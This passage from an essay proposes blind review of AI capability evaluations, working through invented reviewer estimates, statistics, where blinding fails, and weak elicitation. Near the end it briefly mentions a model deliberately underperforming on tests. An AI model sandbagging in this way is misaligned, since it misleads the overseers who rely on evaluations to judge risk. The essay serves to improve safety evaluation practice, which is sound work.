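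The coordinator chooses four research projects, each of which would take a new researcher about a week. Four sources each complete all four projects, producing 16 files: the new model, an older model that definitely can't do an entry-level researcher's job, another company's model, and recently hired researchers who already do that job. Each reviewer reads four files, one from each source and each on a different project, so four reviewers together cover all 16. For each file, the reviewer estimates the probability that its source could do the job today. The question about better tools comes in the second stage, because it would make no sense for a human.

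Suppose five reviewers put the chance that the new model meets the threshold at 5%, five at 15%, four at 30% and two at 45%. All 16 would have ticked the lowest box in the original survey, which covered anything under 50%, and the company could have reported that nobody thought the model likely to meet the threshold. But the average is about 19%, so under a 10% rule the company would have to treat the threshold as reached.

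It matters that the company has already chosen the average, because the median in this example is only 15%. Under a rule to act above 17%, the average would trigger action and the median would not. Someone who saw the answers first could pick whichever statistic gave the result they wanted.

The other files help the company interpret the 19%. Suppose the older model averaged 6% and the human researchers 78%. The reviewers can evidently recognize ability, but they also underrate people who can do the job, so they may be underrating the new model too. If the humans had averaged only 30%, the reviewers would be unable to tell from a week's work who can do the job, and the company should discard the review. It should also set in advance the cutoff for discarding a review.

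Following up with every reviewer would also avoid the error in the original survey, where Anthropic questioned only the people who had given higher answers. In the earlier example, this selective follow-up gave an average count of 3.2, when questioning everyone would have given the true figure of four.

These answers are invented, and the real ones might have been much lower. If all 16 reviewers had put the chance at 1% while giving the human researchers 90%, Anthropic would have had far better support for its conclusion than its survey provided.

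A single review couldn't show whether the blinding had made any difference. If a company told eight of the 16 reviewers which file came from the new model, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points between their estimates and the others'. Detecting a five-point difference would take roughly 125 people in each group, so companies would have to combine the results of many reviews. MacCoun argues that researchers should test blind analysis this way, like any other treatment.

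### Where blinding would fail

Reviewers who use a company's models every day may recognize the new one by its style. Putting everything into one format removes some clues, but a favorite phrase or an unusual way of organizing code could remain. Heavier rewriting might remove the qualities that the reviewers are supposed to judge. MacCoun and Perlmutter see this as a general obstacle, because researchers have to hide the answer while keeping what the analysis needs. If the new model is far better than every earlier one, reviewers will sometimes recognize it by the quality of its work alone.

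The reviewers' guesses would show how serious this is. If all 16 reviewers guessed at random among their four files, about four would identify the new model, and the chance of eight or more doing so would be about 3%. A result that high would suggest that the blind had failed. The review could still be useful, but the company shouldn't call it blind.

Some judgments need context that would identify the model. METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 partly because of the model's months of uneventful public use, and reviewers couldn't consider that evidence without knowing which model it was. The risk of sabotage also depends on how a particular company monitors its systems. Blind review is therefore better for estimating what a model can do than how much harm it will cause.

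Secrecy makes blind review harder. Employees talk about a new model for months before its release, and few people are both qualified to judge work on biological weapons and cleared to see it. Readers outside the company would have to take its word that the reviewers were blind, unless an independent evaluator kept the list of which file came from which source.

The survey described above would also take far longer than the original. If each file took three hours to read, the reviewers would need 192 hours, and the human researchers would need another 160 to complete the projects. The company could reuse the human work for later models if it kept the projects out of their training data. But after only a few days of preliminary results, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its Critical level, and a company shouldn't delay such a warning to finish a blind review. Medical researchers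 once raised a similar objection, that blinded analysts might fail to step in when patients were in danger. MacCoun answered that a separate, unblinded team could watch for emergencies.

A company may also not want a blind review. MacCoun and Perlmutter point out that researchers have little incentive to adopt a method that makes a desirable result harder to get. The same is true of a company that hopes to release a model next month, although a blind review would make a reassuring result more convincing to outsiders.

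Blinding the reviewers also doesn't fix weak elicitation. If Anthropic's testers had given Claude Mythos 5.1 only the usual two hours to design RNA sequences, every blind reviewer would have read weaker work than the model could produce, and might still have judged that work fairly. The same would happen if a model deliberately underperformed. Fixing the time and tools in advance prevents testers from stopping early because they feel sure a model is harmless, but the limits may still be too low. A second team could try to get more out of the model and earn a bonus if it succeeded.
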